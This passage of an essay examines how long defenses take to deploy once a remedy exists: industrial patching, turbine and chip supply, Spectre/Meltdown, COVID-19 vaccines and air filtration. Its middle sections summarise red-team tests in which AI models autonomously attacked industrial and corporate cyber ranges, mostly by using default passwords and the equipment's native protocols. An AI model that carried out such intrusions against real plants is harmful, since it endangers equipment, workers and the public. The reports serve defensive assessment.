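Even when a patch exists, installing it often means restarting the controller, and the process may have to stop while it restarts. Restarting an office server takes an hour or so, but a chemical plant can take days to return to normal production. A faulty update at a plant could also injure someone. Many plants therefore patch only during planned maintenance shutdowns. Refineries typically stop a major unit every three to six years, and most nuclear reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months.

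If patches appear at random times and a plant installs them only at shutdowns, the average wait is half the interval between shutdowns. A refinery unit that stops every four years would wait two years on average for a patch, and at most four. The average wait for a new power transformer in mid-2025 was about two and a half years, so patching such a unit is hardly faster than replacing heavy equipment. The plant can, however, put a firewall in front of the controller in the meantime or stop early for a severe flaw.

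Recovery times after attacks on industrial systems also vary widely. In the *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* by SANS, a security training organization, 22 percent of organizations reported an incident in the past year, and 40 percent of the incidents disrupted operations. Victims detected nearly half of the incidents within 24 hours and contained 60 percent within 48 hours, but almost 20 percent took more than a month to remediate. Some took many months, according to Hoffman's *Don't Just Detect, Restore*. The survey had only 330 respondents, so if all of them answered and each victim described one incident, the recoveries that took more than a month came from about 15 organizations.

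### The software route to physical damage

In 2007, researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent to the equipment that connected it to the grid. The test, known as Aurora, showed that software alone can, within minutes, cause damage that only a factory can repair. Replacing a machine of that kind can take months.

The chance of such an attack and the time to replace the machine can be combined in a simple estimate:

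expected weeks lost per year = yearly chance of destruction × weeks to replace

Suppose a turbine would take 260 weeks to replace and has a 1 percent chance each year (an invented figure) of being destroyed by an attack through its controls. The expected loss is 2.6 weeks of operation a year. Halving either the chance of destruction or the replacement time would reduce the loss to 1.3 weeks. AI could plausibly help lower the chance of destruction by finding and fixing flaws, but it can't do much to shorten the replacement time. Fast software defense can therefore protect equipment that takes years to replace, provided the fixes reach the plant.

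This estimate treats each machine separately, which is risky because plants hundreds of miles apart may use the same model of controller with the same software flaw. To wreck 20 turbines by hand, someone would need to reach 20 sites, but a single piece of attack code might work at all of them.

Patches also fix only flaws, and some industrial equipment is open to attack even when it works as its manufacturer intended. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen had advanced AI models attack an isolated mock factory with real controllers. The models met all eight of the firm's objectives, and one got from the outer boundary to the control systems in just over 16 minutes. They mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own methods of communication. There may be nothing to patch in such cases,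 so the owner has to change the passwords, restrict access or buy newer devices.

Booz Allen sells security services and chose the test's objectives itself, and the models had to get human approval before any physical action. Firewalls and other barriers slowed the models, though the models often found another route. The test is better evidence that AI can shorten an attacker's work than that it could overcome a plant whose staff were actively defending it.

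Some remedies are quick. In the summer of 2026, attackers disrupted controllers at water utilities in more than a dozen US states, according to ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant 'should concern every organization'*. The FBI advised utilities to disconnect their controllers from the public internet, tighten passwords and check for unauthorized changes. Utilities can often take these steps without waiting for a patch or a shutdown. The steps would not prevent an AI from persuading or paying someone on site to damage a machine by hand.

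### A test range with industrial controls

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a simulated industrial network called "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

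AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model then completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The model started each attempt with access to the network, which nobody was defending. A real plant would be harder to break into and would have operators who might notice something wrong. But a new version of one model brought the change from failure to occasional success, in much less time than a refinery runs between shutdowns.

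AISI has since tested models on a better-protected network, though without industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over this simulated company network in every run they completed. The faster model took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Many attacks on industrial sites pass through the company's office network, so the result suggests plants shouldn't rely on that network to stop a capable AI.

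### Power back in hours, controls out for months

On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within one to six hours by sending crews to the substations to operate the switches by hand. This worked because the switches and transformers were undamaged and enough people knew how to run them manually.

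The attackers had also disabled devices that carried commands from the control centers to the substations. More than two months later, the control centers were still not fully working, and staff had to operate some substations by hand. Restoration therefore took hours for electricity but months for remote control. If a second attack had come during those months, the companies would have been short of staff and slower to react to faults. A more automated grid with fewer trained crews might also take longer to restore power.

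A similar gap appeared in Poland on December 29, 2025, when attackers tried to destroy equipment at several energy sites during cold, snowy weather. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, more than 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating power. At a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, security software blocked the destructive program and the heat stayed on.

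The attackers got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down after an attack that began at about 7 a.m. Staff started recovery work at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the network until after 10. The staff reset the affected controllers to their factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control programs, though one damaged controller never started again. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

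The quick recovery made the diagnosis harder because resetting the controllers erased the records of what had happened to them. The plant had at first blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. The weakness turned out to be common in Poland and probably in other countries. Restoring the plant took far less time than finding out what other plants needed to fix, so its fast response did little to shorten the prevention cycle for the rest of the industry. An operator could reduce this conflict between recovery and diagnosis by automatically copying the controllers' records to another machine.

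A small British power plant was offline for four days in July 2026 after an attack that press reports linked to Iran, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). The shutdown had no noticeable effect on the national supply. A security consultant quoted in the article thought four days could count as quick, depending on how much damage the attackers had done.

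In all these cases, the owners temporarily lost control of their machines but still had them, and other plants or manual operation could fill in. Recovery would have taken much longer if the attackers had wrecked the turbines.

### Five years for a gas turbine

Buyers now wait even longer for gas turbines, which drive electric generators, than for transformers. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, writes in Utility Dive that a large turbine takes more than five years from order to delivery. An executive at Mitsubishi Power also gives a figure of five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). AI data centers are one cause of the long waits. Siemens Energy has no free production slots until its 2028 financial year, and S&P Global reports that the company's slots for 2029 and 2030 are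 filling fast.

Buyers of turbines from GE Vernova, the American manufacturer, spend nearly the whole wait in the queue. According to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026), the company had firm orders for 53 gigawatts of turbines in July 2026 and reservations for another 63, or 116 in all. It expected to be building 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily between these targets, the company will deliver about 113 gigawatts from mid-2026 to the end of 2030. A buyer who joined the queue now would therefore get a turbine in early 2031, which matches the delivery date that Jaffe (2026) reports. Some reservations may never become orders, which would shorten the queue.

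As with transformers, putting emergency orders first would help only if there were few of them. At 20 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova produces nearly 0.4 gigawatts a week, about as much as a single very large turbine. Replacing one destroyed turbine might delay other customers by about a week, but replacing 50 would take up about a year's production. A manufacturer may also be able to repair a damaged turbine with spare parts, without taking a place in the queue for new turbines.

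### Engineering the worst failures out of digital reach

Protection that doesn't depend on software can prevent the loss of the turbine. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson argues that critical services shouldn't rely entirely on winning a continuous contest against attackers who use AI. He manages research on cyber sabotage at Idaho National Laboratory, which has developed two methods for redesigning industrial systems, Cyber-Informed Engineering and Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering.

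The second method starts from the harm rather than the attacker. Engineers and managers identify the few failures that the organization could not tolerate. They trace which machines, programs, suppliers and people each failure would involve, then work out how an attacker could cause it. Finally, they change the system so that digital commands alone can't cause the failure, or they limit its effects.

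A mechanical overspeed trip is a simple example. If a turbine spins too fast, a spring-loaded bolt in the shaft moves outward and releases a valve that shuts off the steam. The device responds to the shaft's speed regardless of the controller's commands. An attacker who took over the controller could still stop the turbine but would find it much harder to destroy, and the owner would face a restart instead of a five-year wait. A pressure relief valve protects a boiler in the same way by opening at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise.

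Devices such as overspeed trips also partly answer the objection that a superhuman AI would find a method of attack nobody had thought of. Their designers don't have to predict how an attacker would make a machine run too fast, but they do have to recognize that running too fast is dangerous. An attack could still cause a kind of damage that nobody had anticipated.

Installing these devices can be slow, because a plant may have to wait for a shutdown, and a company with hundreds of plants may need a decade to reach them all. Once installed, a device acts within a fraction of a second and needs no patch when somebody finds a new flaw in the controller. It does need regular physical testing, because valves stick and springs weaken. In recent decades many owners have replaced mechanical trips with electronic ones, which are more precise and easier to test. Electronic trips can also be independent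 of the network, but their owners have to keep them that way.

Steffenson doesn't want to disconnect everything, since digital control is cheap and efficient. He says redesign has become more competitive as the costs of monitoring and response rise, but he gives no figures, and his laboratory develops the methods he recommends. He also concedes that the most exposed industries have strong short-term reasons to stay connected. Similarly, the Cloud Security Alliance argues that closing an unnecessary connection in any computer network removes a route of attack, whereas faster patching only shortens the time a weakness on that route stays open.

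### From wafer to chip plant

A company that loses its controllers in an attack can usually replace them from stock. If many companies need replacements at once, the manufacturers may need more chips, which take months to make. Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that go through hundreds of processing steps, many of them repeated for each layer. A wafer typically spends about three months in the plant, or longer for very advanced chips. Packaging and testing add several weeks.

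Much of that time is waiting, as with transformers, and a plant can rush a few urgent wafers only by delaying the rest.

Designing a complex chip takes roughly two to three years, and an entirely new processor can take longer. Fixing a mistake in an existing design is quicker, especially if engineers need to change only the wiring in the upper layers. The plant can then build the new wiring on wafers that have already been through the early steps, which saves weeks.

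The plant itself takes years to build. CSET, the Georgetown research center, calculated in 2021 that plants built from 1990 to 2020 took an average of about 650 days from the start of construction to production in Taiwan and 740 days in the United States. The American average rose to about 920 days for plants built in the 2010s. These figures exclude planning before construction. They also combine plants of very different sizes, so the difference between the countries is only a rough guide to how much faster Taiwan could rebuild the same plant.

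TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began construction in 2021. It planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, but volume production began in the last quarter of 2024. The project took about four and a half years from announcement to production, even though TSMC already knew how to make the chips and had suppliers for the machines. Replacing a destroyed plant might be faster, because a government could waive permits and customers might give up their places in the queue for machines. If several plants were lost together, their replacements would all need machines from the same few manufacturers, and the chip shortage would affect a misaligned AI as well as everyone else.

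### The fire at Naka

Damage to part of a plant takes months rather than years to repair. For example, on March 19, 2021, a fire struck a production line at the Japanese company Renesas's Naka factory, which makes chips for cars and other products. Renesas resumed production 29 days later, on April 17. Evertiq's *Renesas' Naka fab to return to 100% by the end of May* reported soon afterwards that the line was at just under 10 percent of its former capacity, and that Renesas expected it to reach 50 percent by the end of April and 100 percent by the end of May.

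The line had reached 88 percent of full capacity by the end of May, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9 Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory Naka Factory Fire* (2021). The last replacement machine arrived on May 27 and still had to be set up. The line returned to full capacity on June 24, 97 days after the fire, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021). Renesas expected shipments from the whole building to return to their earlier level in about the third week of July, roughly four months after the fire, with some products recovering sooner than others.

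| Event | Days after the fire |
|---|---|
| Production resumes | 29 |
| Capacity at 88 percent | About 73 |
| Last replacement machine arrives | 69 |
| Capacity back to 100 percent | 97 |
| Shipments expected back to normal | About 120 |

The factory reopened much sooner than it recovered, so counting only the days until it reopened would understate the loss. Renesas also had favorable conditions. The building was still standing, the fire affected only part of the production process, and other factories took over some of the work. Suppliers and customers had a strong reason to help because carmakers were already short of chips.

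### Spectre and Meltdown

Chips can also have hardware flaws, and owners can't replace a chip by downloading an update. The best-known examples are Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018. Both came from a technique that speeds up processors by having them start work that may turn out to be unnecessary. The processor discards unneeded results, but the work leaves traces from which a malicious program may extract passwords or other secrets. Meltdown affected most Intel processors of the previous two decades, and Spectre affected nearly all modern processors.

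Researchers had told the chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre by June 2017, so software companies had about seven months to prepare before the public announcement. They changed operating systems to hide the most sensitive memory from ordinary programs, which blocked Meltdown. Against Spectre, they rewrote parts of browsers and other software, and chipmakers issued new microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor behaves. In January 2018, Intel told customers to stop installing its first update because some computers were restarting unexpectedly. The fixes also slowed some servers considerably, though most home users hardly noticed a difference.

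Intel began selling processors with built-in protection against Meltdown in late 2018, and server chips with similar protection followed in April 2019. These chips didn't need the software patch that slowed older ones. Spectre was harder to fix because it exploits speculative execution, which designers don't want to give up. New chips blocked or weakened some forms of Spectre, but programmers still had to guard against others, and researchers kept finding new variants for years.

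The last step in a hardware repair is waiting for people to replace their computers. Suppose engineers need three months to correct a chip, the factory needs four and a half to make and package it, and owners replace their old machines over five years, a fifth each year (these figures are rounded or invented). The first corrected chip appears after 7.5 months, and the last flawed machine goes out of use after 67.5. An AI that corrected the design instantly would reduce the total to 64.5 months. Manufacturing is also a small part of the total, so the gap between the time needed to design a fix and the time needed to install it is even larger here than in software.

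The software fixes made this wait tolerable, with some loss of speed, but a few hardware flaws can't be fixed with software. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw called checkm8 in the permanent start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple can't change that code on phones it has already sold. The danger is limited because an attacker needs physical access to the phone, and most of those phones are no longer in use. An industrial controller with an unpatchable chip could stay in service for another 20 years, protected only by the external safeguards its owner adds.

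## Vaccines and other defenses against epidemics

The gap between designing a remedy and deploying it was even wider for the COVID-19 vaccines than for faulty chips. Scientists settled the design of one vaccine in two days, but almost everyone who received it waited more than a year for a dose. Trials, manufacture and distribution took up most of that time, while the disease kept spreading.

### From genetic sequence to mass vaccination

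The American company Moderna and a US government laboratory developed the vaccine that took two days to design. It uses messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognize. Designing such a vaccine largely means choosing the instructions, which researchers can do on a computer once they know the virus's genetic sequence.

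The early dates below come from Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*. The later ones come from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organization that funds vaccine development.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since sequence |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
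| January 13 | Scientists finish the vaccine's design | 2 |
| February 7 | Moderna completes the first batch for human trials | 27 |
| February 24 | Moderna ships the batch after testing it | 44 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| July 27 | The large final trial (phase 3) begins | 198 |
| December 18 | The United States authorizes emergency use | 342 |

The design took 0.6 percent of the 342 days. An AI that produced it instantly would have moved the authorization from December 18 to December 16, a speedup of about 1.006 by Amdahl's law. Pfizer and BioNTech were slightly faster, and Britain authorized their vaccine on December 2, after 326 days. The first person outside a trial received a COVID-19 vaccine on December 8.

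For Moderna, 277 of the 342 days fell between the first volunteer's injection and authorization. The first trial gave 45 healthy adults two doses 28 days apart, to check safety and find the right dose. The final trial could not show whether the vaccine worked until enough volunteers had caught the disease. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, reports that 225 people who received a placebo and 11 who received the vaccine fell ill at least 14 days after their first injection. Those cases showed that the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of illness. Such a trial goes faster when more people are falling ill, so AstraZeneca ran late-stage trials in Brazil and South Africa while the northern hemisphere had few cases.

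Waiting for final trial results was partly a choice. China authorized Sinopharm's vaccine on July 22, 2020, and Russia authorized the Gamaleya institute's on August 11, both without those results and based on data about safety and immune response. CEPI found that these early approvals caused no evident harm, but no regulator that the World Health Organization (WHO) classes as stringent did the same. If an early vaccine had failed, people might have trusted the next one less.

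The defense cycle continued after authorization, because factories still had to make billions of doses and health workers had to inject them. The WHO wanted every country to vaccinate 40 percent of its people by the end of 2021, almost two years after the virus's genetic sequence became public. More than 90 countries missed that target, and over 40 missed even the 20 percent that COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing program, had aimed for. COVAX lacked money for early orders, and export bans and production problems delayed its supplies. Even so, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, based on official death counts, that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year.

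### What made these vaccines fast

The first COVID-19 vaccines took a fifth to a tenth as long to develop as the earlier vaccines that CEPI used for comparison. Final trials lasted about four months instead of 26 to 48, and regulators finished their reviews in less than a month instead of a year.

The two-day design of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 depended on years of preparation. Scientists had learned from research on two related diseases, SARS and MERS, which part of a coronavirus a vaccine should imitate and how to keep that part in the right shape. Moderna had also tried its mRNA technique on other viruses, with up to $125 million from the US government for a Zika vaccine. Design would probably take much longer for a virus from an unfamiliar family, so an AI that shortened it could save more than two days.

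Companies also overlapped steps they normally take one after another. Pfizer and BioNTech tested several versions of their vaccine at once and merged the second and third phases of their trials. They went from the first volunteer to the final phase in 95 days, compared with 133 for Moderna. AstraZeneca began commercial production in early summer 2020, months before anyone knew whether its vaccine worked, and would have had to throw the doses away if the vaccine had failed. Companies could take such risks because governments and other funders put up unprecedented sums, partly by ordering doses in advance.

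Developers also saved time between steps, when a project waits for a committee or a handover to another team. CEPI estimates that they cut these waits from about 12 months to less than three weeks. Moderna's teams met the chief executive daily and could make many decisions themselves. Pfizer used AI to clean its trial data and finished within 22 hours of the last entry, instead of the usual three to six weeks. This saved at least 20 days, ten times what Moderna would have saved if designing its vaccine had taken no time at all. The physical work of making and injecting a vaccine therefore caused only part of the delay, and organizations could remove much of the rest when they had enough money and a strong enough reason.

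### The 100 Days Mission

By the time Britain authorized the first vaccine, 1.6 million people had died of COVID-19, according to official counts. In 2021 CEPI proposed a much faster target, the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 governments endorsed. Its goal is to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat.

CEPI thinks that developers could reach 250 to 300 days by combining the best practices of 2020. Its plan for 100 days has three stages:

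- In about 30 days, developers adapt an existing prototype vaccine and make the first batches.
- In about 60 days, they test it in a rapidly growing group of volunteers.
- In about 10 days, regulators complete a review that they began during the trials.

Moderna took 65 days to reach its first volunteer and another 277 to reach authorization. The plan allows about 30 days for the first stage and 70 for the second. It would save 35 days before the trials and 207 during trials and review, which is about 86 percent of the total saving. AI might help choose a design or predict side effects, but CEPI warned in 2022 that gaps in biological knowledge limited such predictions.

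To save that much time on trials, regulators would have to authorize a vaccine on evidence of a good immune response, before enough volunteers had fallen ill to show that it prevented disease. Only the people at highest risk would receive it at first, while larger trials continued. A full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to appear, which limits how quickly trials can gather this evidence. Researchers are looking for earlier signs of a response, and a single-dose vaccine would avoid the wait for a second dose.

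The other savings would require scientists to already have prototype vaccines for many virus families, hospitals to have trial networks running, and manufacturers to have factories that can switch products within days. CEPI doesn't expect 100 days to be possible or wise in every outbreak, and gives a range that extends beyond 300 days. Some diseases may never have a vaccine, as the long search for one against HIV suggests.

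Having a vaccine by day 100 would still leave most people unprotected. The Center for Global Development, a research organization, has called for a "second 100 days mission" to make and distribute enough doses, which would make the vaccine widely available around day 200.

### Progress and money

Governments set up the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, a temporary body whose mandate ends in March 2027, to track the mission. Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report*, published in January 2026, concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the diseases the secretariat follows had moved to a later trial phase since its previous assessment. Treatments were further behind, and a new coalition to develop them was due to start work in 2026 with limited funding.

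Even before the largest cuts, spending on COVID-19 research fell by 18 percent in the 2024 financial year, and spending on the other priority diseases fell by 29 percent. Funding for technologies that developers can adapt to many diseases, such as mRNA, rose by 21 percent. But the US government was the largest funder of those technologies, and in August 2025 its biomedical development agency, BARDA, ended 22 mRNA projects. Officials valued the cuts at $500 million, which the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks was probably the contracts' maximum value. The US government also closed Project NextGen, its program for better COVID-19 vaccines, and a network of research centers for antiviral drugs.

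In May 2025 the US health department withdrew its support for a late-stage Moderna vaccine against pandemic flu. CEPI agreed in December to help pay for the final trial, so other funders can replace some of the lost money.

The cuts matter for cycle times because mRNA is one of the quickest vaccine technologies to adapt. CEPI thinks a first batch of an mRNA vaccine could be made within five weeks. But other technologies were not far behind in 2020, and Sinopharm's inactivated-virus vaccine entered its final trial 12 days before Moderna's mRNA vaccine. Less mRNA research would probably make the 100-day target harder to reach but not rule out a vaccine within a year.

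AI-based vaccine research has continued to advance. The secretariat mentions CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine and VaxSeer, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and recommends that the organizations behind the mission treat AI as a core tool. But this research also relies on public money from the United States and Europe. In an emergency, a better design tool can't replace a factory or trial network that governments have stopped funding.

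### Twenty doublings in 100 days

Even a vaccine that met the target could come too late for a fast epidemic. If the number of infected people doubles every five days, it grows over *t* days by a factor of

2^(t/5)

If infections double every five days, they grow by a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576, in 100 days. A hundred infected people would become about 105 million if nothing slowed the spread. Starting from one person, growth at this rate would exceed the world's population after 33 doublings, or 165 days, which is about half the time the fastest COVID-19 vaccine took to reach authorization.

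Real epidemics slow down before that, and slower growth leads to far fewer infections. The number of infected people grows 1,024-fold in 100 days if it doubles every 10 days, but only 32-fold if it doubles every 20 days.

A simple model shows how much protection this requires. Let R be the number of people whom each infected person infects, and D the average number of days for which a person is infectious. Then

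daily growth rate = (R − 1)/D

Suppose D is 7 days (an invented figure). A doubling time of five days corresponds to an R of about 1.97. If masks, cleaner air or other measures cut transmission by 30 percent, R falls to 1.38 and the doubling time rises to about 13 days. The number of infected people then grows about 225-fold in 100 days instead of a millionfold. Without those measures, a vaccine would have to stop the epidemic by day 39 to limit growth to the same 225-fold. If the measures cut transmission by half, R falls just below 1 and the epidemic shrinks.

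A vaccine that arrives on day 100 can be very useful if other measures have already slowed the disease, but may be almost useless if nothing has. Vaccination may not have to be so fast if less demanding measures can keep R close to 1 until enough people have had a dose, which qualifies Amodei's worry that defenders can't organize it quickly enough.

### How many lives an earlier vaccine would have saved

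*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) estimates what meeting the 100-day target would have achieved in the COVID-19 pandemic. It uses an epidemic model fitted to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. In the model, each country begins vaccinating 232 days earlier than it did and then continues at its actual pace. The global campaign therefore starts on April 20, 2020, 100 days after the virus's genetic sequence became public, instead of on December 8.

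If governments had imposed the same restrictions as they actually did, the earlier start to vaccination would have prevented an estimated 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57 percent of the excess deaths in that period. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the prevented deaths. Many of these countries had received too few doses before the severe delta wave of 2021.

The estimate depends on what people would have done with an earlier vaccine. If governments had lifted restrictions soon after vaccinating enough people, the number of deaths prevented would have fallen to 5.76 million, but each country would have had about 70 fewer days of restrictions on average. In another version, governments kept their restrictions, factories made enough vaccine and every country reached 40 percent coverage within a year. This faster vaccination raised the number of deaths prevented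 by 2.7 million, to 11.01 million.

CEPI paid for the study, though Barnsley and colleagues say they had full freedom in designing it. The model favors the mission by assuming that the first countries start vaccinating on day 100, whereas CEPI promises only that a vaccine will be ready for authorization and large-scale manufacture by then. The results can't show what would happen in an epidemic without restrictions, because lockdowns and other measures were already slowing COVID-19 in April 2020.

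### Cleaner air

Restrictions slow a disease, but they are costly, and people have to accept them again in each emergency. Protection already in place, such as air filtration, could prevent some of the same transmission without an emergency response. A filter catches airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus they carry, much as an overspeed trip stops a turbine whatever made it run too fast.

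In a well-mixed room at a steady state, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to the rate at which ventilation, filters and other processes remove it. Engineers express this rate in air changes per hour. Going from two to eight air changes per hour, or adding a filter with the same effect, leaves a quarter as much virus in the air. Since 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended at least five air changes per hour. People who talk face to face benefit less, because they breathe each other's air before a filter can clean it.

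Some evidence from real buildings supports the calculation. Researchers in the Italian region of Marche compared COVID-19 cases in more than 10,000 classrooms during the 2021–22 school year. In the roughly 300 with mechanical ventilation, a student's risk of infection was at least 74 percent lower. The researchers didn't assign ventilation at random, so schools that had it may have differed in other ways.

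Far-UVC lamps could clean air much faster than ventilation alone. They emit ultraviolet light at a wavelength that damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin or the surface of the eye, so people can stay in the room. In a 2022 experiment, British and American researchers released bacteria into a room-sized chamber ventilated at three air changes per hour. Five lamps reduced the number of live bacteria in the air by 98 percent, equivalent to another 184 air changes per hour. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms that use them still need ventilation.

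Tests in an empty chamber don't measure how many infections the lamps would prevent. Trials of older ultraviolet lamps, which have to shine above people's heads, suggest that the benefit can be much smaller. In schools near Philadelphia around 1940, measles spread far less in classrooms with lamps. Later school trials elsewhere found little benefit, probably because the children also met on buses and outside school. A randomized trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no statistically significant reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure.

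How quickly a country can reduce airborne infection depends partly on the equipment already installed in its buildings. A school can buy a portable filter now and plug it in the day it arrives. Improving the ventilation of a whole country's buildings would take years. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for reducing airborne infection, but owners don't have to follow it unless local rules require it. Far-UVC lamps are still rare.

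### Respirators and early warning

Respirators, which are tight-fitting masks, protect people wherever they go. The common N95 type stops at least 95 percent of test particles, although a poor fit lets more through. How many people wear respirators matters as much as how well they filter. In a trial in Bangladeshi villages during the COVID-19 pandemic, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9 percent. The villagers wore cloth and surgical masks, which fit less tightly than respirators.

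Stockpiled respirators, like spare transformers and unlike built-in air filters, help only if someone notices the threat and hands them out. Stocks also run down. The US government distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would reduce the number needed, since a worker can wear the same one for months.

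Genetic sequencing could provide early warning of an outbreak. Vitalik Buterin points out that PCR, the usual laboratory test, finds only sequences its designers already know. Broader sequencing reads whatever genetic material a sample contains, so it can reveal an unfamiliar virus in sewage or in a patient with an unexplained illness. If infections double every five days, finding the disease 20 days earlier means one sixteenth as many people are infected when the response begins.

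In November 2021, scientists in Botswana identified the omicron variant of COVID-19 in samples from four travelers and quickly notified the WHO. Vaccine developers soon began adapting their products. Laboratories everywhere were already watching that virus, though, and a new disease would be harder to recognize. Some airports and cities now sequence sewage, but the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat still lists limited early detection among the weaknesses that the outbreaks of 2025 exposed. Governments may also hesitate to report an outbreak for fear that other countries will close their borders.

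### Checking Buterin's estimate

Buterin's forecast that such measures could cut airborne transmission by a factor of 10 to 20 combines three guesses. He suggests a fourfold reduction from better air, a threefold reduction from people learning at once that they are infected and should quarantine, and a 1.5-fold reduction from strengthening the immune defenses of the airways. Multiplied together, they give

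4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin argues that this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, "even measles". A disease's basic reproduction number is the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. For measles it is usually given as 12 to 18. Dividing by 18 reduces it to between 0.67 and 1. At 1, each case would still cause one more, so an outbreak would neither grow nor shrink. A tenfold reduction, the lower end of Buterin's forecast, would leave each case causing 1.2 to 1.8 more, and measles would spread among people without immunity.

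Buterin cites no evidence for the three factors. The Italian classrooms make the fourfold reduction plausible for a well-equipped building, but people also infect one another in homes, buses and crowds. If 70 percent of infections occur in places that get cleaner air, a fourfold reduction there leaves 0.3 + 0.7/4 = 0.475 of the original transmission, an overall reduction by a factor of only about 2.1. The quarantine factor requires tests that find an infection within hours without anyone having to request a test, which Buterin describes as still under development. If only half of infected people received such a result and stayed at home, that factor would fall from 3 to 1.5.

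The table applies these invented limits to measles and to a disease with a basic reproduction number of 3, roughly that of the first strain of COVID-19. A result below 1 means the disease dies out.

| Assumption | Total reduction | Measles | Disease starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's three factors | 18-fold | 0.67–1.0 | 0.17 |
| Clean air covers 70 percent of infections | 9.5-fold | 1.3–1.9 | 0.32 |
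| Half of infected people also fail to quarantine | 4.7-fold | 2.5–3.8 | 0.63 |

The claim about measles holds only if the measures reach at least as many people as Buterin assumes. If they reach fewer, they would slow the spread of a disease that contagious, but people would still need a vaccine to stop it. For the less contagious disease, the measures could fall well short of his forecast and still stop an outbreak without a vaccine.

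## How far AI has shortened physical work

Designing a defense faster saves little time when most of the wait is for trials, factories or installers, so AI would help defenders much more if it could shorten those steps too. Laboratories already report large gains, though often in cost or the number of experiments rather than in time. Forecasts for factories and construction go much further, and the highest is for an economy that doubles its output every year.

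### Limits on what intelligence can do

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei uses an idea from economics to explain why even a very capable AI would not transform the world overnight. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Likewise, more intelligence helps with a task only until something else runs short. He guesses at five such limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
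- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the behavior of governments.
- Physical laws can't be broken at all.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually. It might, for example, develop a cell test that replaces an animal experiment, or help improve the clinical trial system. He calls the speed and order of such changes the key question. He thinks AI could make the discoveries that drive most progress in biology come at least ten times as fast, but defenders need a workaround to be ready before an attack.

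Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put numbers on the limits that biology sets. They use a relative of Amdahl's law:

research time = compressible time / speedup + fixed time

One example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent on biological processes that nobody can speed up, such as the growth of cells or tumors.

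| Scenario | Mental work (months) | Other laboratory work (months) | Fixed biology (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 |
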